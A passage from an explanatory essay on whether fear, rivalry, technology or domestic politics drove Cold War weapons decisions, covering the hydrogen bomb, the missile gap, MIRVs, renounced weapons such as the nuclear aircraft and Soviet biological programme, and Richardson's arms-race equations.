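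The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much earlier than most American officials had expected. The test prompted the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, although the government's own scientific advisers tried to prevent this. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. The first American device, tested in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

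The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and industrial experts chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949 to consider whether the United States should start an all-out programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but all eight members present recommended against such an effort. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build the weapon because it could destroy whole populations. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

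The two other members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could perfect such a bomb without testing it, and other countries would probably detect a test. An American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test only weeks earlier. A government that feared falling behind but didn't want to dominate should have found the idea attractive.

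The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. They were describing the payoff S, the result of holding back alone. Acheson, by then secretary of state, doubted that setting an example could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson and two other advisers for about seven minutes. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

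Truman asked what Soviet scientists could do because his advisers had no firm evidence of their actual work. Soviet archives have since shown that the fear was justified. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Soviet physicists studying fusion weapons from 1946. In 1948 the government set up a second group, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon proposed a workable design. In February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision, the Soviet leadership ordered scientists to build and test a bomb. The announcement may have sped up a Soviet programme that was already under way.

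The Soviet programme was partly a response to American research. In the spring of 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and was spying for Moscow, passed on information about American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet government expanded its own work that June. Soviet leaders were reacting to an American programme that had made little progress, and the Americans feared a Soviet programme that they could not see.

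Historians still disagree about whether the United States should have delayed developing the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it could safely have waited to begin a full programme until after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. He thought the United States would probably still have had a true hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, or at worst a little later. In the meantime it had more than a thousand atomic bombs, and in 1952 it had tested an atomic bomb over 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

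Holloway doubts that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. Stalin had shown little interest in arms control and had little reason to trust a promise from Washington. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued their own program either way.

York and Holloway can both be right, because York mainly asks whether restraint was safe and Holloway asks whether it would have been mutual. If York is right, the United States could have waited safely, as Britain did with ironclads, and had much less to fear from falling behind than Truman believed. But Truman had to decide without knowing how far the Soviet Union had got, soon after a surprise had made American forecasts look complacent.

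Domestic pressure also favoured the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, campaigned for it, as did the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. But the most senior scientists in the weapons programme opposed it, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, at first voted three to two against. This opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that laboratories simply push new weapons on governments.

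The case that Washington acted purely out of fear is weakest in explaining why it never tried the Fermi and Rabi proposal. In 1952 a panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime research, suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement to ban such tests. The government went ahead with the test three days before a presidential election. Officials may have distrusted Stalin too much to offer an agreement, or they may have preferred to be first.

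### The missile gap

The alarm over missiles began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and then used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. American intelligence knew that Soviet factories could produce missiles in large numbers and assumed that they would. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the assumption by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

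| American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
| --- | --- |
| August 1958, forecast for 1960 | 100 missiles |
| August 1958, forecast for 1961 or 1962 | 500 missiles |
| June 1961, for that summer | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961, for that month | 10 to 25 launchers |
| What the Soviet Union had in 1961 | 4 operational launch pads, and a few more at its test site |

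The first Soviet missile was a poor weapon. It was huge, took many hours to prepare and needed an elaborate launch site, so Khrushchev decided to wait for a better type. American analysts had wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union was building as many missiles as it could, much as the Admiralty had misjudged Germany in 1909.

In June 1961 Air Force intelligence thought that the Soviet Union had at least 120 missile launchers, while the Army and the Navy, using the same evidence, thought it had only a few. The Air Force was asking for more missiles of its own, which would have competed with Army and Navy programmes for money. Analysts may have believed what they wrote, but the pattern is what one would expect if each service chose the estimate that suited its programme.

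Alarm over a missile gap helped Kennedy in the 1960 election and brought orders to missile manufacturers. It also helped Khrushchev, at least for a time, because other governments took his threats more seriously. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding missiles ready for use. But the flights had not covered the whole country, and they were secret, so he could not describe them in public.

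Satellite photographs showed in September 1961 that estimates of the Soviet missile force had been too high. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Kennedy had already ordered a large increase in missile production that spring, when the estimates were still high, and his administration did not reverse it. By 1967 the United States had 1,710 missiles, made up of 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titans and 656 missiles on submarines.

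Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said in a 1967 speech that he had needed to insure against a Soviet build-up that might have happened. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. His argument has some merit, since missiles took years to build and the Soviet Union had the factories to expand its arsenal. But a government that wanted only insurance could have ordered fewer missiles and kept its production lines ready to make more.

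In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the political scientist Desmond Ball concluded that the number of missiles owed more to bargaining in Washington than to strategic calculation. Some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minutemen. The journalist David Halberstam tells a story in which White House advisers asked McNamara whether 450 would do as well as the 950 he was requesting. He said they would, but that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered.

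Domestic pressure therefore explains the size of the missile force better than fear or rivalry does. McNamara's ceiling also counts against zero-sum rivalry as an explanation. He kept to about 1,000 Minutemen although the Air Force wanted more, and the United States did not add launchers when the Soviet Union overtook it in land-based missiles around 1970. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and type of long-range nuclear weapons. The offer is ambiguous evidence, because the United States was far ahead and Huntington had expected the stronger side to propose freezes. The Soviet Union refused a freeze that would have kept it in second place.

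### Missiles with several warheads

McNamara could hold down the number of missiles partly because engineers had found a way to put more warheads on each one. In a MIRV, a small manoeuvring stage carries several warheads through space and releases them one by one toward separate targets. Engineers had developed similar stages so that one rocket could place several satellites in different orbits. Buzan had this kind of overlap between space technology and weapons in mind when he described the technological imperative.

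Officials justified MIRVs mainly as a response to Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union built a defence around Moscow that eventually had 64 interceptors. If each could destroy one warhead, seven missiles with ten warheads apiece would be enough to overwhelm it. American analysts were more worried by a larger network that they first noticed near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Some, especially in Air Force and defence intelligence, believed that it could shoot down missiles, which would have meant a defence covering much of the country. The CIA was more doubtful, and by the late 1960s most analysts accepted that the Tallinn system was meant for use against aircraft.

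Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), the most detailed study of the decision, finds that several groups of engineers and planners came up with the idea independently in the early 1960s. The Navy wanted to get past defences around cities; the Air Force wanted to hit more military targets, including missile silos; and McNamara wanted an argument against buying more missiles. All three could support MIRVs without agreeing on their purpose, so the programme had few opponents when it would have been easiest to stop. Greenwood concludes that technical opportunity, the interests of the services, the preferences of senior officials and uncertainty about Soviet defences all contributed to the decision, and that none of them explains it alone.

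The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in August 1968 and deployed them in 1970. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an unusual case of mutual restraint, limited each country to 200 interceptors. The United States then needed far fewer MIRVs to overcome missile defences, but it still completed the programme, putting three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of roughly 6,600. Even if a surprise attack had destroyed nine-tenths of these warheads, the rest would have outnumbered the permitted Soviet interceptors by more than three to one.

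Supporters gave other reasons to continue, arguing that MIRVs would protect the United States if the Soviet Union abandoned the ABM Treaty and would cover a growing list of targets. Planners may have sincerely believed both arguments. But the programme had not shrunk in proportion after the United States learned that the Tallinn system could not stop missiles and the treaty limited the defences that could. If the programme had depended on fear of those defences, it should have shrunk more.

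The two governments discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. Washington proposed to ban testing and deployment and wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. Moscow, which had not yet tested a MIRV, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The American terms would have kept the Soviet Union from learning how to build MIRVs, while the Soviet terms would have let it catch up in testing and given the United States no good way to check on production. Each side was bargaining over the American lead as well as the danger MIRVs posed to both. A ban on flight tests would have been easiest to agree on before August 1968, because neither side had an advantage to protect until then.

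The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973. Its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more or heavier warheads, which added to the American insecurity that Glaser describes. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the negotiations as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

Gray rejects the idea that American restraint would have produced Soviet restraint. In 1968 to 1970, opponents of MIRVs and of Safeguard, the planned American missile defence, warned that each would provoke a Soviet response. Gray points out that the Soviet Union went on to deploy missiles well suited to defeating Safeguard even though the treaty limiting missile defences had stopped the system. He thinks Soviet planners wanted to be able to destroy American missiles in any case, and welcomed the treaty because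 it closed off a competition in which they were nearly a decade behind. On this reading, the Soviet Union feared falling behind in missile defence and wanted an advantage in offensive missiles.

### Whether laboratories or foreign advances came first

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the two superpowers developed new weapons. His main case was the small battlefield nuclear weapons that both armies acquired. In the United States, the idea came from scientists at the weapons laboratories, who saw that smaller bombs were possible and promoted them with allies among military officers. Foreign threats mattered mainly later, when events such as the Korean War helped supporters win over senior officials and Congress.

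Soviet weapons designers had less freedom to promote their own ideas. Secrecy kept them apart, and a centralised system gave officials little reward for taking risks. Large programmes usually began when political leaders saw a foreign advance and ordered a response. The Soviet effort to match American battlefield nuclear weapons sped up after the United States sent such weapons to Europe.

MIRVs fit Evangelista's pattern well. American engineers had the idea before anyone had found the Tallinn system, and the Soviet Union tested MIRVs five years after the United States did. The hydrogen bomb fits less well on the American side, because the decisive push came from politicians and military leaders after a Soviet test. The pattern also fits less well where the Soviet Union was first, as it was with an intercontinental missile and with a missile defence around its capital. The missile can be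 called a response to the American bombers based around Soviet borders, but if any weapon can count as a response to some earlier foreign advantage, the theory becomes very hard to disprove.

Evangelista's account also seems to contradict Gray, who thinks most Soviet programmes followed their own five-year plans. Much of the disagreement disappears if foreign advances determined which new kinds of weapon the Soviet Union took up, and the plans determined how quickly it built them.

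The contrast between the United States and the Soviet Union may depend as much on who was ahead as on how they were governed. A leading country has few foreign weapons to copy, so new ideas have to come from its own laboratories, while a country that is behind can see what to build by watching the leader. The United States was both the technological leader and the Soviet Union's enemy, so Soviet responses could have come from fear of falling behind in technology or from fear of the United States in particular.

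### Which motive fits which decision

| American decision | Whom it measured itself against | When the danger proved smaller | Paying to hold the rival back | A limit it could verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | Germany, which it credited with American knowledge | It continued | Yes, against the Soviet Union from 1944 | Both sides' 1946 plans left the other exposed |
| Hydrogen bomb | What Soviet scientists might achieve | The danger was real | No special effort | It never proposed a ban on tests |
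| More missiles | Forecasts of Soviet missiles | It continued, up to a ceiling | No special effort | It offered a freeze while ahead |
| MIRVs | Soviet missile defences, then lists of targets | It continued | No special effort | It offered a ban on terms that kept its lead |

Fear of falling behind best explains why the United States started work on the atomic bomb and later built the hydrogen bomb. In each case officials mostly feared one enemy's scientists, so the evidence supports the action-reaction model more than the technological imperative in the strict sense. The imperative explains the origin of MIRVs better than it explains either bomb, since the technology came partly from space rockets and several groups had the idea at once. But it cannot explain why the United States deployed thousands of MIRVs before any other country had one.

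Domestic pressure best explains the size of the missile force and the survival of the MIRV programme after its main justification had weakened. It also helped ensure that the atomic bomb was completed. Rivalry is clearest in Groves's efforts to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, and it probably contributed to the Air Force's interest in destroying Soviet silos. But all four decisions can be explained without a zero-sum motive, and such a motive is hard to reconcile with the slow production of bombs before 1949 and McNamara's ceiling on missiles.

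## Technologies that states gave up or chose not to match

If advancing technology left states no real choice, they would rarely refuse a weapon within their reach, least of all one that a rival was working on. Refusals are therefore a test of the technological imperative. The United States built the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, a large missile force and MIRVs, so there is little to learn from those decisions about when governments refuse a weapon. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and many more have the industry to make them, but a country without a serious enemy loses little by refusing. The five cases below are stronger evidence against the imperative, because each government had a capable rival and either had spent heavily on the technology or had the means to build more.

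### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered bomber could in principle have stayed in the air for a week or more. The United States began work on one in 1946. By 1961 the programme had cost $1,040 million, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

Each superpower's work on nuclear-powered bombers encouraged the other's. Raymond Garthoff, who worked for the CIA at the time, describes in *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (2016) how the US Air Force put a working reactor aboard a modified bomber to test the shielding. The reactor did not drive the engines, but Soviet intelligence took a flight in December 1955 as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber, and Soviet work sped up. In 1959 the head of the Soviet atomic energy administration told Garthoff privately that his country had a programme because "it would be foolish not to".

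American intelligence had little evidence of a Soviet programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Between 1958 and 1963, Air Force intelligence chiefs repeatedly added dissenting notes to official estimates, arguing that the Soviet Union might be further ahead than other agencies believed. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber was already flying. President Eisenhower said no intelligence supported the story. Aviation Week's retrospective, *1958*, calls the report a hoax and says it helped to extend funding for the American programme for a few more years.

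President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft in March 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961), he said that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect and that reaching a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. In the same message he asked for ten more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles. Manufacturers protested loudly, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget* (1961), but did not reverse the decision.

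Kennedy cancelled the American nuclear-powered aircraft programme in 1961 without knowing whether the Soviet Union would give up its own. That June, American intelligence still believed that the Soviets could have flown a test aircraft partly on nuclear power the year before. In fact they first flew a bomber with a reactor aboard that summer, found that they could not shield the crew well enough, and cancelled their programme too, without any agreement between the two governments. Fear of the rival had prolonged both programmes, but it was not enough to keep them going once missiles could do the same job.

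American estimates of the Soviet programme also became less alarming. Garthoff finds that this change followed Washington's doubts about its own aircraft more closely than any news from the Soviet Union, as one would expect if officials had been using the Soviet programme to justify spending on the American one.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He knew that the Soviet Union might not follow. The State Department's guide to the decision papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, lists a CIA briefing on Soviet chemical and biological warfare among the papers for the National Security Council meeting a week earlier. Time's *Banning the Germs* (1969) reported that the Pentagon had insisted the United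 States needed such weapons to match Soviet capability. However, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review that led to the decision.

Officials played down the military value of biological weapons, but secret American field trials had shown that they could kill huge numbers of people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons were not worth the effort, because a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb" would have offset the American nuclear arsenal. For similar reasons, the British Admiralty had avoided introducing ships that would make its own fleet obsolete. Giving up biological weapons also did not leave the United States defenceless, since it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

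Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide. According to Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection and its ban on research before agreeing on a text. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

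### The Soviet programme and limits that nobody can check

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including plants that could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000.

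Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating, and the Americans had given them reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Ken Alibek, later a senior manager in the Soviet programme, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon.

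The effect of this belief is less clear. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought it might have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the false messages did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right if Soviet leaders would have cheated anyway but built more anthrax capacity because of the messages.

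Fear of American cheating poorly explains the Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole. The programme had existed since 1928, when no other country had one. Soviet intelligence found no secret American site in the two decades after 1971, yet the work continued. Soviet delivery systems could have hit NATO forces in Europe, but they could not reach the continental United States except for Alaska. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the general staff and officials of the Military Industrial Commission. The scientists also used it to fund work in molecular genetics, a field in which Soviet biology had fallen badly behind.

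The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so the United States could not prove that it had ended its weapons program, and the Soviet Union could secretly continue its own. The West learned the scale of the deception only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing. Biological weapons are unusually easy to hide because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In 1992 Russia promised to open its military laboratories to visitors, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified.

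The convention did not fail completely, however. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations in the 1980s but did not resume its own offensive programme. It could accept being the only one to hold back because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. In the two-sided arming game, its fear component was small. A limit that nobody can check may therefore hold for a state that would lose little if its rival cheated, but it will do little to restrain a state that is tempted or suspicious.

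### The limit on missile defences

Missile defences were much easier to monitor. They needed launch sites and enormous radars that took years to build, and satellites could photograph both. In 1983 the United States spotted a large, unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

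American officials doubted the value of missile defence from the start. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, found "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead", according to minutes of the National Security Council (1969). Nixon still announced the Safeguard system nine days later. The main difficulty was that an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

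In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union halved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limit to 100 interceptors each, all at one site. The United States finished its Safeguard site in North Dakota in 1975, after spending roughly $6 billion on the system, and Congress voted within months to close it. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States chose not to match them even though the treaty allowed it to.

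Both countries continued research on missile defence, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against other states, such as North Korea, that were acquiring long-range missiles. The treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, so it did not address threats from other states.

### Sweden's abandoned bomb

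Sweden was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had the scientists and industry to build nuclear weapons. Its defence research institute began studying them in 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, called publicly for Sweden to acquire them, and planners later considered about 100 small weapons for use against an invasion. The government put off a decision for years while it funded research on protection against nuclear attack, which also kept open the option of building a bomb.

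Support for a Swedish nuclear bomb had mostly gone by the mid-1960s, and Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Historians such as Thomas Jonter, in *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016), give several reasons. The bomb would have competed for money with modern conventional weapons such as the Viggen combat aircraft. Many members of the governing Social Democratic party opposed it. Swedish leaders had reason to expect Western help in a major war, and a small nuclear force might have made the country a more likely target.

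By not building a bomb, Sweden accepted a permanent lag behind the Soviet Union, a dangerous neighbour that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. But it kept building advanced aircraft and submarines, partly with money that a bomb would have used up. A medium-sized country cannot keep up in every technology, so it has to keep up where a lag would do the most harm.

### China's small arsenal

China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. The United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads at their peaks, but in 2020 the Pentagon still estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s.

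Poverty and political turmoil explain some of this restraint, but probably not all of it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China apparently stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, and that its existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads. If so, China left most of its potential arsenal unbuilt for decades. The US Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to build more than it did, projecting in 1984 that it could have over 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020.

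Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in 2010 that Chinese leaders had long believed a few nuclear weapons able to survive an attack were enough to deter one. They also argued that domestic politics had slowed the development of China's nuclear strategy. Meanwhile China gradually improved its missiles and submarines, following other powers in the quality of its weapons but not in their number. Navies before 1914 had similarly adopted the new types of ship but built them in different numbers.

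That restraint has weakened. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that China has about 620 warheads, some of them for missiles it is still deploying. The Pentagon's latest report puts the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projects more than 1,000 by 2030. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has repeatedly underestimated the growth of China's arsenal. That is a fair criticism of recent reports, though the forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s were too high.

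China's motives for its nuclear expansion are uncertain. The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world* quotes the Chinese government's insistence that it "never has and never will" engage in a nuclear arms race. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* (2026) summarises the specialist Tong Zhao's argument that Beijing acted mostly because it believed apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Zhao also sees a broader aim of undermining American confidence in its own dominance, which is closer to rivalry. But he adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy.

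Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China will reach parity with the United States. Even 1,500 warheads in 2035, a projection the Pentagon has stopped repeating, would be less than half the present American stockpile. An expansion on this scale could come from fear that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons had made a small force unsafe, or it could be an early stage of something more ambitious. The basic technology of nuclear warheads has changed little in decades, so in either case China seems to be comparing itself with the United States rather than with a technological frontier.

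### Whether these weapons were simply not useful

A defender of the technological imperative can reply that states keep up only with useful weapons, and that these were not useful. This reply is convincing for the nuclear aircraft, since Kennedy gave that reason at the time and the Soviet Union reached much the same conclusion from its own tests. It is also partly convincing for missile defences, which a large attack could overwhelm.

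This argument is less convincing in the other cases. American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, and the Soviet Union valued them enough to have 65,000 people work on them. Sweden's supreme commander wanted a nuclear bomb. For decades, both superpowers acted as if they needed far more than a few hundred nuclear warheads.

The reply that states give up only useless weapons is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that a state refused it. No refusal could then count against the theory. A defender has to judge usefulness before looking at the decision, by asking how the weapon performed in trials, whether the armed services wanted it, and whether rivals were paying for it. By this test, the strong claim that states must acquire every effective weapon within their reach is false.

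A weaker claim is that states must keep up their knowledge of a technology, whether or not they buy the weapon. Kennedy kept some reactor research going, Nixon kept defensive biological research, and both superpowers continued to study missile defence. Sweden is the hardest case for this claim to explain, because it ended its nuclear weapons research in the early 1970s while it still faced a Soviet threat. The weaker claim can at least be proved wrong, but it explains why states have laboratories better than it explains the size of their arsenals.

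### The conditions that went with restraint

| What the state declined | Military value in its own eyes | What it relied on instead | Could it check on its rival? | Cost of going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American nuclear aircraft | Low | Missiles | Poorly | At least $1 billion more |
| American biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | No | Modest |
| American missile defences | Low against a large attack | The threat of retaliation | Yes, by satellite | High |
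| Swedish bomb | High at first, then disputed | Conventional forces and likely Western help | The rival already had the weapon | High for a small country |
| Larger Chinese arsenal | Low until recently | A small retaliatory force | The rival already had the weapon | High for a poor country |

High cost made restraint more attractive in four of the five cases, but it does not explain Nixon's decision. Only the limit on missile defences depended on verification. In the other four cases, governments held back without waiting for a promise from their rivals, because they thought they could tolerate being behind.

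All five governments had some other way to protect themselves, in most cases another powerful weapon. Kennedy cancelled one bomber while ordering more missiles, and Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept a nuclear arsenal. A state can therefore give up a particular technology and still compete. But its restraint can end when that alternative starts to look unsafe, as may have happened in China.

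Having a safe alternative was not enough by itself to make a state give up a weapon. The Soviet Union had as strong a nuclear deterrent as the United States and expanded its biological programme anyway. The United States deployed MIRVs even though it already had enough missiles to retaliate. In both cases, influential people inside the government wanted the weapon, and nobody with the power to stop it wanted to. In the programmes that Kennedy and Nixon ended, by contrast, the president was willing to overrule the services and firms that wanted to continue.

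## Statistical and experimental tests

A few weapons programmes may be unrepresentative, even if they are well documented, so researchers have also compared arming across many countries and run experiments. Most of the statistical work starts from Richardson's equations for the action-reaction model.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson supposed that a state changes its stock of arms for three reasons: its rival's arms, the cost of its own, and grievances that would make it arm anyway. If x is one state's stock and y is its rival's, the first state's stock changes each year by

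ky − ax + g

and the rival's stock changes by

lx − by + h.

The reaction coefficients, k and l, are the amounts each state adds for every unit of arms the other has. The fatigue coefficients, a and b, measure how strongly the burden of each state's own arms restrains it. The grievance terms, g and h, are the amounts each would add if neither had any arms. The two stocks level off if a × b is greater than k × l. If a × b is smaller and both states have grievances, the stocks grow without limit.

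Suppose that a and b are both 0.4, k and l are both 0.2, and g and h are both 10. The competition is stable because a × b, which is 0.16, is greater than k × l, which is 0.04. A state that starts level with its rival at 20 units adds 4 because of the rival, gives up 8 because of the cost and adds 10 out of grievance, which takes it to 26. The next year it reaches 30.8, and both states eventually level off at 50. If k and l are 0.5 instead, k × l rises to 0.25, and each state goes from 20 to 32, then 45.2, then 59.7. The increases grow every year until something outside the equations, such as a war or a treaty, stops them.

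Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. He added together the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and compared each year's increase with the total. The four points lay almost on a straight line, as the equations predict. But four points are very few, and other kinds of accelerating growth would produce much the same line. Shortt (2009), in *Arms Racing, Coercion and War*, recalls Richardson's remark that once models of arms races reached 98 per cent accuracy, researchers could begin to judge them by other standards, but the models have not come close to that accuracy.

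Even a more accurate model would not be enough to identify the motive. Suppose a state wants m times as many arms as its rival, where m is 1 for parity and 1.6 for the margin Britain sought over Germany. Each year it closes a fraction k of the gap between what it has and what it wants, so its stock changes by k(my − x) − ax + g, or kmy − (k + a)x + g. From data on the two stocks, a statistician can estimate km and k + a, but not m. If the estimates are 0.32 and 0.5, the state may want a 60 per cent lead, with k at 0.2 and a at 0.3, or only parity, with k at 0.32 and a at 0.18. Both versions predict the same stocks in every year. Only separate evidence, such as a planning paper or a reliable measure of how much the cost restrained the government, could show which is right.

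### Why Cold War budgets showed so little reaction

When political scientists fitted equations like these to Cold War budgets, the rival's spending often explained very little. In a 1981 study of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found that domestic politics and economics explained military spending better. Last year's budget usually predicted this year's much better than anything the rival had done. The domestic structure model predicts this result, but there are also technical reasons why a real reaction might not show up in the data.

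Figures for Soviet defence spending were guesses. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the rouble cost of Soviet defence, mostly because it had misjudged prices, not because the Soviet Union had built more. A researcher using the new figures would be testing whether Washington had responded to spending it did not know about at the time. American budgets had a different problem, since they included the cost of fighting in Korea and Vietnam as well as that of competing with Moscow.

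Timing is just as much of a problem. If Gray was right that a major weapon took about ten years to develop, spending on a response would be spread over a decade, and some of it might come before the rival's weapon had appeared. With only about forty annual budgets from the Cold War, a researcher who can choose any delay between one year and ten has a fair chance of finding a false reaction or missing a real one.

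Technology adds to the difficulty because it affects both sides at once. If two states ignore each other completely, but each replaces 100 aircraft a year and the price of an up-to-date aircraft rises by 5 per cent a year everywhere, their budgets will rise together and be 63 per cent higher after ten years. A regression of one budget on the other would give a coefficient of 1, as if each state had matched the other's spending increases.

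The usual remedy is to remove the shared trend and analyse only departures from it. This gives the right answer for these two states, but if they had been driving each other's spending up by a steady 5 per cent, it would remove the reaction along with the trend. Technology can also hide a reaction by offsetting its cost. If a state spent £1 billion on missiles to answer its neighbour's new bombers in the same year that better electronics saved it £1 billion on radar, its budget would not change.

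Reactions to a rival's military spending are sometimes easier to detect between neighbours. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found evidence of a Richardson-type arms race between India and Pakistan, but little between Greece and Turkey. Greece and Turkey were also rivals, so finding no reaction in budgets is weak evidence that a government was ignoring its rival.

Arms exports offer another test, since outsiders can often count the aircraft and tanks that a superpower delivers. David Kinsella's time-series study of superpower arms transfers, *Rivalry, Reaction, and Weapons Proliferation* (2002), found a loosely coupled action-reaction process amid military-technological change. The superpowers' deliveries were connected, but neither side simply matched the other. Rivalry and technology could both have played a part. When Moscow sent fighters to a client, it might have been answering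 an American delivery to the client's enemy or clearing out an old model because a better one had come into production, and the record of deliveries would look much the same in either case.

### Established rivals and the spread of drones

Budget studies usually begin with two states already regarded as competitors. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, instead examined whether arms races happen mainly between established rivals, and found that they do. This counts against explaining surges in arming by technology alone, because new technology is available to friends and enemies alike. If it were enough to start a race, races should occur fairly often between states with no serious quarrel.

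The finding applies less to the steady modernisation that Buzan was mainly describing, because researchers count only unusually fast build-ups as races. In earlier work, for example, Diehl counted a mutual build-up when both states raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. A rule like this can also count two states that are both arming against a third, and it can't separate fear from zero-sum aims, because established rivals have plenty of reason for both.

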